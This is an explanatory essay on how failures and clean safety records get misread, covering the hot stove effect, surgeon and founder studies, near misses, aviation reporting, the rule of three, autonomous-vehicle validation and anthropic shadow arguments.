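A bust worsens the undersampling of failures by closing many firms at once. The people left to explain what the boom taught are mostly those whose bets paid off, and later founders may copy their habits without hearing from anyone who had the same habits and failed.

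### The hot stove

Studying survivors may make people too fond of risk, but failing can make them too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this excess caution the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one.

Say that a new technology pays 30 half the time and loses 10 the other half, for an average gain of 10, while a safe alternative pays nothing. A hundred investors each try the technology once. Fifty of them lose 10, conclude that it loses money and never try it again. The other fifty carry on until they have learned that the true average is 10. The average belief in the whole group is now zero:

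(50 × −10 + 50 × 10) / 100 = 0

As a group, the investors think a good technology is worthless, even though each has drawn a reasonable conclusion from their own results. The fifty lucky investors' first estimate of 30 was much too high, but further attempts corrected it. The unlucky investors' estimate was much too low, and they stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected it.

Few technologies are abandoned by everyone. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to people who still choose the option that looks worse, but less often. They collect less evidence about it, so their underestimates take longer to correct than their overestimates.

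This milder version resembles what happened to neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simplest neural networks could not recognise certain patterns. Many researchers took this as evidence against the whole approach and moved to other kinds of AI. But networks with more layers can recognise those patterns, and a practical way to train them became widely known in 1986. AI as a whole also went through two "winters", in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s, when disappointing results led governments and companies to cut funding.

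A few researchers kept working on neural networks throughout, and their results eventually showed that the field had been too pessimistic. It's hard to say how much the pessimism delayed progress. Computers in the 1970s were far too slow to run anything like a modern network, so progress might have been slow even with generous funding.

A setback in gene therapy was both informative and discouraging. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder, which diet and medicine kept under control. He died in September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus that carried a working copy of a gene. American regulators halted the university's gene-therapy trials. Investigators later found that researchers elsewhere had also failed to report many serious side effects promptly, so other scientists had lacked evidence they needed.

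Researchers learned from Gelsinger's death that the virus used in his trial could be deadly at high doses. But companies and investors also became warier of all gene therapy, including methods that used other viruses. The first gene therapy for an inherited disease approved in the United States, in 2017, used one of those other viruses. By then, James Wilson, who had led the institute that ran the trial, had turned to the same family of viruses, and his laboratory discovered versions that doctors now use in treatments.

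Some people learned from the failure, but the field probably learned more slowly because there were fewer trials. Some of the delay was justified. A few years after Gelsinger died, several children in a French gene-therapy trial developed leukaemia, which would have slowed the field even if investors had been enthusiastic.

### Do organisations learn from failing?

To measure learning from failure, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, a period with 426 failures. According to strategy+business, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. Madsen and Desai also estimated that organisations kept 89 percent of the knowledge from a failure after a year, but only 34 percent of the knowledge from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 70 percent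 of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4 percent from a success.

Bennett and Snyder found a serious problem with the usual method of testing whether failures teach. Researchers typically use a regression to predict whether an attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. When Bennett and Snyder applied this method to random data, in which nobody could have learned anything, it regularly produced strong evidence of learning from failure.

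To see why, imagine a hospital that never learns and loses one patient in 100 purely by chance. Look at the operations after its first death, up to and including its second. Throughout this stretch the number of earlier deaths is one, while the number of earlier successes keeps rising. The stretch has to end with a death, because that's how we defined it. The same is true of every stretch between deaths, so the regression finds that successes make a death more likely. But the hospital's overall risk isn't rising, so the regression has to balance this by finding that past deaths make another death *less* likely. (The usual tests of statistical significance also fail here, because running totals don't behave as those tests assume.)

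Bennett and Snyder then compared random data with the records of American liver transplants. In the random data, each past death appeared to lower the next patient's chance of dying within a day by 0.35 percentage points, from a base of 1.18 percent. In the real records, the apparent effect was about half as large. A researcher with only the real records might have concluded that transplant centres learn a great deal from their failures.

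A better test was whether a patient's death made the next patient at the same centre any safer. In about 111,600 transplants between 1989 and 2011, it did not. If anything, the next patient's chance of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher. Earlier deaths generally had no clear association with the outcome. The test covers only the next ten operations, so it would miss a centre that took a year to change its procedures. It could also miss learning if two deaths in a row had a shared cause, such as a staff shortage.

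According to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the award committee considered the qualitative studies more informative on this question than the large statistical ones. In the qualitative studies, Edmondson and others found that learning from failure is rare. But Bennett and Snyder note that they have not refuted the earlier papers, whose other controls may reduce the problem.

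Rocket engineers did learn to reduce failures. According to NASA (2013), new methods in the 1950s and 1960s cut the failure rate of robotic spacecraft from around 50 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. These methods included backup components, tests that imitated the conditions of space, and systems engineering, which brought formal design reviews and better communication between teams. Failures presumably prompted some of these changes, but the tests also let engineers find faults on the ground before they caused a failure.

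### Surgeons and founders

Surgeons may learn more from their colleagues' failures than from their own. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were taking up a new kind of bypass operation, performed without stopping the heart. The data cover 6,516 operations over ten years, and about 3 percent of the patients died in hospital. The middle column of the table follows from the paper's regression coefficients.

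| Earlier experience | Effect of one more case on the odds that a patient dies | Effect of one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of the surgeon's own patients | +19% | Results 76% worse |
| The surgeon's own successes | −0.7% | Results 46% better |
| Deaths of colleagues' patients at the same hospital | −3.5% | Results 37.5% better |

A single success has a tiny effect, but a surgeon has about 32 successes for every death. Their combined effect slightly outweighs that of the death, so the odds that the next patient dies fall by about 6 percent over such a run. The surgeons therefore improved with practice, even though they got worse after their own failures.

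KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, a body of psychological research on how people explain events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people involved. A surgeon who thinks a patient was too ill to save sees no reason to change anything, but when a colleague's patient dies, the same surgeon may ask what the colleague did wrong. The data can't confirm this explanation because they don't record what surgeons thought.

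The flaw Bennett and Snyder identified probably doesn't explain the result for surgeons' own patients. That flaw makes failures look helpful and successes look harmful, but KC and colleagues found the opposite. Surgeons with more past deaths also didn't have measurably riskier patients, though the records may have missed some of the risk. The finding about surgeons' colleagues is less certain because it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

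A later study of more than 300 heart surgeons in California, by Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park, reached a different conclusion. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that surgeons' results improved as their own failures accumulated, but only up to a point, and then got worse. Surgeons with elite training or specialist qualifications reached that point later. Lee and Park think that each failure offers more to learn from but also reduces the motivation to learn. The two studies might be consistent if most of the Massachusetts surgeons were past the turning point, but nobody has shown that they were.

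The evidence on founders is more relevant to the claim about booms. Gompers and colleagues studied 8,753 founders of American companies that raised venture capital, mostly between 1986 and 2000. Other things being equal, a founder whose previous company had gone public had a 30 percent chance of taking the next one public. The chance was 21 percent for first-time founders and 22 percent for those who had failed before, so on the face of it, founders learned almost nothing from failing.

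That comparison is slightly unfair to the founders who failed, because they were probably less able on average than the first-timers, who include all the future winners. Suppose that ability never changes and that every founder tries twice. The second round would then have the same overall success rate as the first, 21 percent. The winners from the first round succeed 30 percent of the time, so the losers' rate, *x*, has to satisfy

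0.21 × 30 + 0.79 × *x* = 21

which gives about 18.6 percent. The founders who had failed actually managed 22 percent, so they may have learned enough to add three or four percentage points.

But the sample includes only founders who persuaded venture capitalists to back them again, and investors presumably picked the more promising ones. That selection could account for the whole improvement. People are also more willing to work for or buy from a founder with a good record, which would help past winners even if they were no more able than anyone else.

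Researchers who looked beyond venture capital have found more varied results. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) cites one study that found success after failure and another in which founders who had succeeded failed the next time and then succeeded again. Failure evidently doesn't prevent later success, but these findings give little reason to think people learn especially well from it.

### Lucky escapes

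A near miss lets people learn about a danger without suffering harm, but they often take it as a sign that they are safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In their first experiment, people rated the manager of a space mission whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Students gave the manager similar ratings for the near miss and the success, and so did NASA employees and contractors. The manager who failed got much worse ratings, although only luck separated the failure from the near miss.

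In further experiments, participants decided whether to risk damaging the wheels of a simulated Mars rover. Dillon and Tinsley's screenshots show that both groups in one experiment received the same data about past failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about a near miss. People who knew about a near miss were more willing to take the risk. They may have understood the odds, but the danger felt smaller to them, and they acted on that feeling.

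How people interpret a near miss can reverse this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines near misses that include hurricanes that left a person's house undamaged. People who thought of the near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took fewer precautions next time, while people who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

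AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for safety professionals, distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses. A near miss looks resilient if people think their precautions worked and vulnerable if they think they were lucky. Sometimes the precautions did work, so it would be a mistake to treat every near miss as a warning. To tell the difference, investigators have to find out what stopped the accident and whether it would stop the next one.

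Investors who lived through a mild bust may have been safe because banks had lent little to the companies that failed, or because the central bank happened to have room for large cuts in interest rates. If they remember only that they survived, they may borrow more in the next boom.

### How aviation keeps its failures

Aviation has institutions designed to preserve the lessons of accidents. Flight recorders preserve evidence of a crash even if everyone on board dies. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the crash independently of both the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Its investigators look for causes rather than assigning blame, and American law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. The board publishes its findings, so an airline can learn from a competitor's accident.

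NASA collects reports of less serious events through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers can describe their own mistakes in confidence, and NASA removes their names before releasing the reports. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. These protections remove much of the fear of blame that Edmondson found in other organisations. Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers computer security, recommends a similar system for its own field, partly because outsiders can analyse the reports.

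But the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. The blog quotes a New York Times finding that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. This could mean that flying had become more dangerous or that crews had become more willing to report. Investigators have to read the reports to tell which. An LSE review of a book by Carl Macrae, who studied airline investigators at work, describes the rules of thumb they use to decide which small deviations matter.

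Even airlines learn more readily from accidents than from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American carriers in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016). They found, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), that airlines improved their safety after their own and other airlines' accidents, but changed their procedures after a near miss only if it had shown obvious signs of major risk. Madsen thinks that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that apparently harmless ones "might be slipping through the cracks".

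In January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* reports that near misses had been recorded in the airspace around the airport for years. The industry had this evidence, but nobody used it in time to keep the helicopters away from the airliners.

Some of the statistical evidence that airlines learn from accidents may also be unreliable. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports Desai's statement that older airlines with more experience of failure have fewer accidents. Bennett and Snyder list an airline study among those that used a method similar to the one they criticise. Still, investigators can often trace a crash to a particular part or procedure and then check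 whether airlines have changed it. Such a change is stronger evidence of learning than a correlation between past and future accidents.

When a technology company fails, no investigator has to find out why. A bankruptcy court decides who gets the remaining money, and it can usually do that without finding out why customers didn't want the product. Former executives can explain the failure in interviews, but they have reputations to protect, and nobody has to check what they say.

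### How to check whether a failure taught anything

Someone who claims that a particular failure was informative should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Did anybody record the attempts as well as the failures?** The record should include near misses and companies that closed quietly. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the failed attempts differed from the successful ones.
2. **Did investigators test the supposed cause?** They should be able to point to similar attempts that lacked the cause and succeeded, or reproduce the failure in an experiment.
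3. **Can people outside the failed organisation read the findings?** A lesson that only its former managers know may disappear with them.
4. **Did anyone make a costly change because of it?** Delaying a launch or giving up a profitable route is better evidence than a promise to do better.
5. **Does the next attempt share the cause?** If it uses a different technology or different financing, somebody has to explain why the old finding still applies.
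6. **Is anybody still trying?** If one failure ended all the attempts, mistaken conclusions about it will go uncorrected.
7. **Did results improve by more than chance would explain?** Results usually get better after an unusually bad year even if nobody learns anything, so the comparison should be with similar organisations that did not have the lesson.

A stock-market bust tends to do badly on the second question, because many start-ups run out of money before anyone has tested their ideas.

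The Columbia disaster is a much better example of a failure that taught something. Investigators fired a piece of foam at a panel from a shuttle wing and knocked a large hole in it, which confirmed that foam could have caused the damage. The commission published its findings, and NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years while it made changes. When Discovery launched in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off again. It missed the shuttle and the crew landed safely, but this time NASA grounded the fleet.

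## What a record without catastrophe can prove

Defenders of technology booms can also point out that countries have recovered from every bust on the usual list, and that none of those busts ended in a permanent catastrophe. This record is evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, whatever happened before. The probability of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean run is very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high values of *p*. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

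(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. Thirty such trials are still consistent with a failure rate near 10 percent.

The usual list of technology busts has perhaps ten entries. That is slightly too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 percent. So even if the list were complete and unbiased, ten survivable busts in a row would be compatible with one bust in four being catastrophic.

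The rule of three gives the limit that the record can establish without any other knowledge, not a prediction. If thirty people eat a new brand of bread and none of them dies, the limit is one death in ten customers, but nobody concludes that the bread might be that deadly, because we already know a lot about bread.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated 275 million in 2016 because they used a slightly higher death rate. A single death raises the requirement from 300 million to about 470 million.

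Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, made a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had seven crashes involving death or serious injury in 2015, or one every 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it matches that record.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, told San Francisco officials in 2023 that proving the cars were safe would take more than 100 million miles of driving. Each driverless car company had by then driven about 5 million miles in the city. In his presentation, *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, he compared declaring victory at that point to collecting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon.

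By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the largest operator, had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo found, in an analysis Fortune reported that November, that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The injury figure can be informative because injuries are common. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, then Waymo's cars had 180. Chance can easily move a count of 180 up or down by about 27 (twice its square root), which would put the reduction between 79 and 85 percent. The 1,000 is invented, but chance can't explain the difference if the counts are anywhere near that size.

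Deaths are much rarer. At the human rate, 270 million miles would bring 2.7 deaths on average, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 7 percent chance of covering that distance without one (e^−2.7 ≈ 0.07). A clean record would therefore fall just short of the usual standard of proof, though it would be strong evidence that the cars were not twice as deadly as people. What counts as a clean record is also debatable. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and somebody in another car died. Whether that crash counts depends on whether an analyst includes every fatal crash involving the cars or only deaths caused by the software.

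Deaths may have fallen as much as injuries, but the rare crashes that kill people could have different causes from the common ones that bruise them. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman lists behaviours that should worry people even if nobody has yet been hurt, such as driving past stopped school buses and entering closed construction areas. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered closed construction areas. Waymo says that nobody was hurt, so these incidents do not appear in the injury figures.

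### New software, shared weather and rare disasters

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. Koopman points out that each software update, change of equipment or new operating area can make past data a worse guide to the future. Suppose a company drives 270 million miles without a death, split equally among nine versions of its software. The latest version has only 30 million miles, so under the rule its death rate could still be as high as ten per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Treating every update as a completely new car would be too harsh, but somebody has to judge how much the older miles should count, because that can't be determined from mileage alone.

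Even a small change can make a clean record a poor guide to future safety. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, used guidance software that had a clean record on Ariane 4. But the new rocket gained sideways speed faster, and one number became too large for the space programmers had set aside for it. The rocket veered off course and broke up within a minute. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts the probability that the initial control system would destroy the rocket at 100 percent.

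Engineers may hope that changes help, since they fix faults as they find them. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict further improvement. In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object that finding rare faults this way takes an infeasible amount of driving, and that the method typically assumes repairs introduce no new faults. For example, if a car has 1,000 faults that each cause one accident per 100 million miles, it will have an accident every 100,000 miles on average. Fixing one fault lowers the accident rate by only 0.1 percent, so engineers would need 500 accidents to halve it. Bishop and colleagues add that with machine learning, repeated repairs might simply make the failure rate go up and down.

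The trials also have to be independent. If 300 trials come in 30 groups of ten, and all ten trials in a group have the same outcome, they count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. A thousand cars that run the same software in the same dry summer provide little evidence of how any of them will handle snow.

A modern car can record many trials that are far from independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's next planned move or intervenes. Every decision counts as a trial, so the total soon reaches tens of thousands, but many successive decisions concern the same car approaching the same object. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if it doesn't distinguish needless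 interventions from missed dangers, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

Finally, the rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail, but not on how much harm each failure does. This matters when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total. For example, a technology that kills 100 people every year has the same average death toll as one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. After 50 years, the first has killed 5,000 people, while the second has a 95 percent chance of having killed nobody. Anyone comparing only these records would almost certainly pick the second, although it is no safer on average.

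### A billion hours without a failure

Some systems have to be so reliable that no practical test could show that they are. Regulators require catastrophic failures in airliners to be so unlikely that none is expected in the life of all the aircraft of a type, which means a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate that many.

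Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this problem well known in 1993, in a paper on what they called ultra-high dependability. They showed how little a clean record says about a much longer future. Suppose that a system has run for a time *t* without failing, and that before it started, every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible. The probability that it will run for a further time *s* is

∫e^(−λ(*t*+*s*))dλ / ∫e^(−λ*t*)dλ = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

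A system that has run for one year without a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of a second such year, but only a 9 percent chance of ten more. Anyone who wants to be confident about the next ten years therefore needs other evidence that the system is safe.

Aviation regulators in the West accept this and don't ask for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. They check that its developers followed demanding procedures. This approach seems to have worked well. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that its software met the safety requirements. The mistakes have been in the requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with the danger that one faulty sensor could mislead the flight controls.

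Knowing how a system works can be much stronger evidence of its safety than its record. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. That is a better reason for confidence than any number of years without an explosion. They see no equivalent for machine learning, where nobody understands in detail how a trained system works and testing it from outside gives "very low confidence".

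### Expanding a fleet on its own record

In practice, companies start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know how much confidence an early record without failures can justify. They used Bayes' rule, which requires a starting probability for each possible failure rate. Those probabilities are hard to defend, so they asked the assessor only for *F*, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. They called the method conservative Bayesian inference because it fills in the rest with the assumptions that make future operation most dangerous.

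Write *x* for the probability that a *faulty* system would have got through its past operation without an accident, and *k* for the length of future operation as a multiple of the past. The chance of an accident in future is then

(1 − *F*)(*x* − *x*^(*k*+1)) / (*F* + (1 − *F*)*x*)

The numerator is the chance that the system is faulty, has had no accident so far and will have one in the future. The denominator is the chance of a clean record. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to fail soon, so the worst case is in between. With *F* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the worst case is *x* ≈ 0.69, which gives a 6 percent chance of an accident.

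The table shows how confident an assessor would have to be at the start to be 95 percent confident of no accidents later.

| Future operation compared with past | Confidence needed at the start that the system has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 4% as long | 7% |
| 20% as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

A record without catastrophe is quite useful for justifying confidence about a short further period. But someone who wants to be 95 percent sure of avoiding catastrophe over a future 100 times as long as the past has to be about 95 percent sure before considering the record, so the record adds next to nothing.

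Expansion also shortens the future period that a clean record can justify. With a starting confidence of 92 percent, one clean year justifies five more if the fleet stays the same size. If new cars join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so six times the operation takes √6 ≈ 2.45 times as long. The same clean year then justifies less than a year and a half more.

Strong prior knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues report that someone already 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. It is hard to see what would justify that confidence in a new kind of car. They think their method suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as mines, and, for cars meant for public roads, only early testing. The method also assumes that neither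 the vehicle nor its use changes, and a single accident would destroy all the confidence built up.

Assessors also can't safely choose cautious assumptions by instinct. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assumption that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. For example, the worst case for estimating the chance of an accident next year is different from the worst case for judging whether the accident rate is below some limit.

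In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk, Koopman argues that gaining confidence this way exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased deployment of updates does too. His objection covers "probably perfect" arguments, which, like Bishop and colleagues' argument, start from a probability that the system has no dangerous fault. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that testing for safety without a driver "is unsafe".

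The rule of three helps explain his concern. If a company drives a million miles without a serious crash, the rate could still be as high as three per million miles. If it then drives ten million miles at that rate, it should expect 30 serious crashes. The people in those crashes would have borne the risk so that the company could find out how large it was.

*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a reply to demands for huge test distances, defends trial deployment because it can be stopped. A company first learns what it can from simulators, test tracks and cars with safety drivers. It then removes the drivers, watches the cars closely and withdraws them if they have too many incidents. Cars that fall far short of the safety goal would be off the road quickly.

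This works well for faults that cause frequent, minor accidents, which would show up while the fleet was small. If Waymo's reduction in injuries carries over to deaths, excessive caution would also have led to more deaths. But the plan depends on a warning before serious harm, and a rare fault that affects every car at once might not give one. Koopman would rather base expansion on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for why the system is safe. A safety case can be wrong too, but outsiders can check it for mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

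### When failure leaves nobody to count it

After a car crash or a market crash, people can still record what happened. Some other disasters would leave nobody to observe them, and the resulting selection effect is called observer selection.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it makes people underestimate natural catastrophes. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Let *P* be the probability of such an eruption in some long period, and *Q* the probability that humanity survives one. People can be around afterwards in two ways: there was no eruption, with probability 1 − *P*, or there was one and they survived it, with probability *PQ*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that survivors will find an eruption in their past:

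*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and 50 of those would still have people. The other 500 would have no eruption and would still have people. An eruption would appear in the records of 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, so survivors who treated that frequency as the risk would estimate it at 9 percent when it was actually 50 percent.

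| Chance of surviving an eruption (*Q*) | Share of survivors with an eruption in their past, if *P* = 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% |

The first row applies to almost every technology in the history books. Observer selection matters only for failures that would remove the observers, and nobody's existence depended on the outcome of the railway manias or the dot-com crash. *Q* was therefore 1, and the formula reduces to *P*. The bias in lists of successful booms is ordinary survivorship bias.

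Ćirković had used the same example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) to argue that Earth's past is a poor guide to how often catastrophes strike habitable planets. He and his colleagues point out that we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because we wouldn't be here. As with Wald's aircraft, evidence from outside the record can help. Astronomers can search directly for asteroids near Earth. They can also count craters on the Moon, although they are hard to date and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

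### Is survival itself evidence?

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this argument is mistaken. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts the formula but denies that survivors should distrust their records. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had other evidence.

Suppose that people have lived through 11 of these periods and found signs of one eruption, a rate of 9 percent, and that they know *Q* is 0.1. According to the shadow argument, the true chance of an eruption could easily be 50 percent. The table compares that with a true chance of 1 in 11.

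| | If the true chance is 50% | If the true chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Together, the two rows favour 1 in 11 over 50 percent by a factor of about 72. The second row alone favours 50 percent, but the first row shows that people would hardly ever survive so long in a world that dangerous. Thomas says that proponents of the shadow commit base-rate neglect, like a doctor who looks at a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

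The algebra shows why the correction always disappears. With *n* periods, *k* eruptions and none of them fatal, the probability of the whole record is

[*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] *P*ᵏ(1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ

The last factor does not depend on *P*, so it can't affect which values of *P* fit the evidence better. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads *k* times in *n* flips, so the value of *P* that fits best is *k*/*n*.

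Thomas then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens anyone. Jill would exist even if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so there is no observer selection in her case. She estimates the chance of an eruption from how often they have happened on Earth. Jack has the same geological facts, and the only important thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should make his estimate differ from hers.

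To explain why the shadow seems so much like survivorship bias, Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet that differ only in how the researcher chooses the subjects. If the researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet, their age is no evidence that it works, because the researcher would have found centenarians whether or not it did. But if the researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them live to 100 on the diet, that is excellent evidence that it works.

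Defenders of the shadow can reply that we are more like the centenarians. If the universe has billions of planets, somebody will survive somewhere even if catastrophes are common, and only survivors can wonder about their luck. Thomas answers that we know more specifically that life survived on *this* planet, which would have been unlikely if catastrophes were common. He admits that philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists, or from being one particular observer among many. His view requires us to use ordinary chances for events on Earth and not to worry too much about what someone with no idea who or where they were should believe.

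I think Thomas is probably right about the volcano, but even if that's wrong, merely conditioning on survival can't justify a higher estimate of the risk than we had before looking at the record. Suppose the world is either dangerous, with a 1 percent chance of lasting this long, or safe, with a 99 percent chance, and that both seem equally likely at first. If survival counts as evidence, the probability of a dangerous world falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. If it doesn't count, because we were bound to observe it, we lose the comfort of a clean record, but the probability stays at 50 percent.

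### Two hundred thousand years of humanity

The dispute matters less than one might expect for natural extinction risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they consider a risk that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is 10 percent, so the risk is probably lower than that. (The rule of three, which uses a 5 percent standard, gives 1 in 67,000.) Using the roughly 2 million years since our genus appeared, they lower the 10 percent limit to 1 in 870,000.

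They then checked whether observer selection could have misled them. A species might need a long time to develop language and science, and only species that survived that long could look back at their own history. In their simplest model, where this development happens by chance in a single step, observer selection never as much as doubled the limits.

Lucky survivors in a very dangerous world would usually have developed quickly. Suppose that species typically last 1,000 years but need a million years to become observers. The few that make it will mostly do so within a few thousand years, before something kills them, so they will have a short history. Our history is long, so we probably did not survive a world that dangerous. The argument fails if development takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, because every species that can ask the question would then have a long history. Snyder-Beattie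 and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. Thomas thinks that even their correction is unnecessary, since we could have died out during the long wait.

A similar disagreement concerns catastrophes that could destroy a whole region of space. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid observer selection by using the date of Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would be on planets that formed early, and Earth formed fairly late. By Thomas's account, their method shows with 95 percent confidence that these events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. He gets 4.5 billion years by again applying the rule of three, this time to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang alone, which have passed without such a catastrophe.

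None of this helps with dangers people have created recently. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that they can offer "no similar guarantee" for nuclear or biological warfare, which our ancestors never faced.

### Nuclear near misses

Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war with each other. By 2026 that makes 77 years without such a war, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.9 percent for the annual risk. At that rate, a nuclear war within 18 years would be slightly more likely than not. The true risk may be much lower, but the absence of war can't show that by itself. The years also aren't independent trials of an unchanging system, because weapons, leaders and alliances have changed several times.

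Turchin, who defends the anthropic shadow, lists nuclear war among the catastrophes whose risk it may have led people to underestimate. Any such underestimate could only be small, because most nuclear wars would probably leave many people alive to record them. If *Q*, the chance that people survive such a war, were 90 percent, survivors would estimate a true risk of 50 percent as 47 percent, even if the shadow argument is right.

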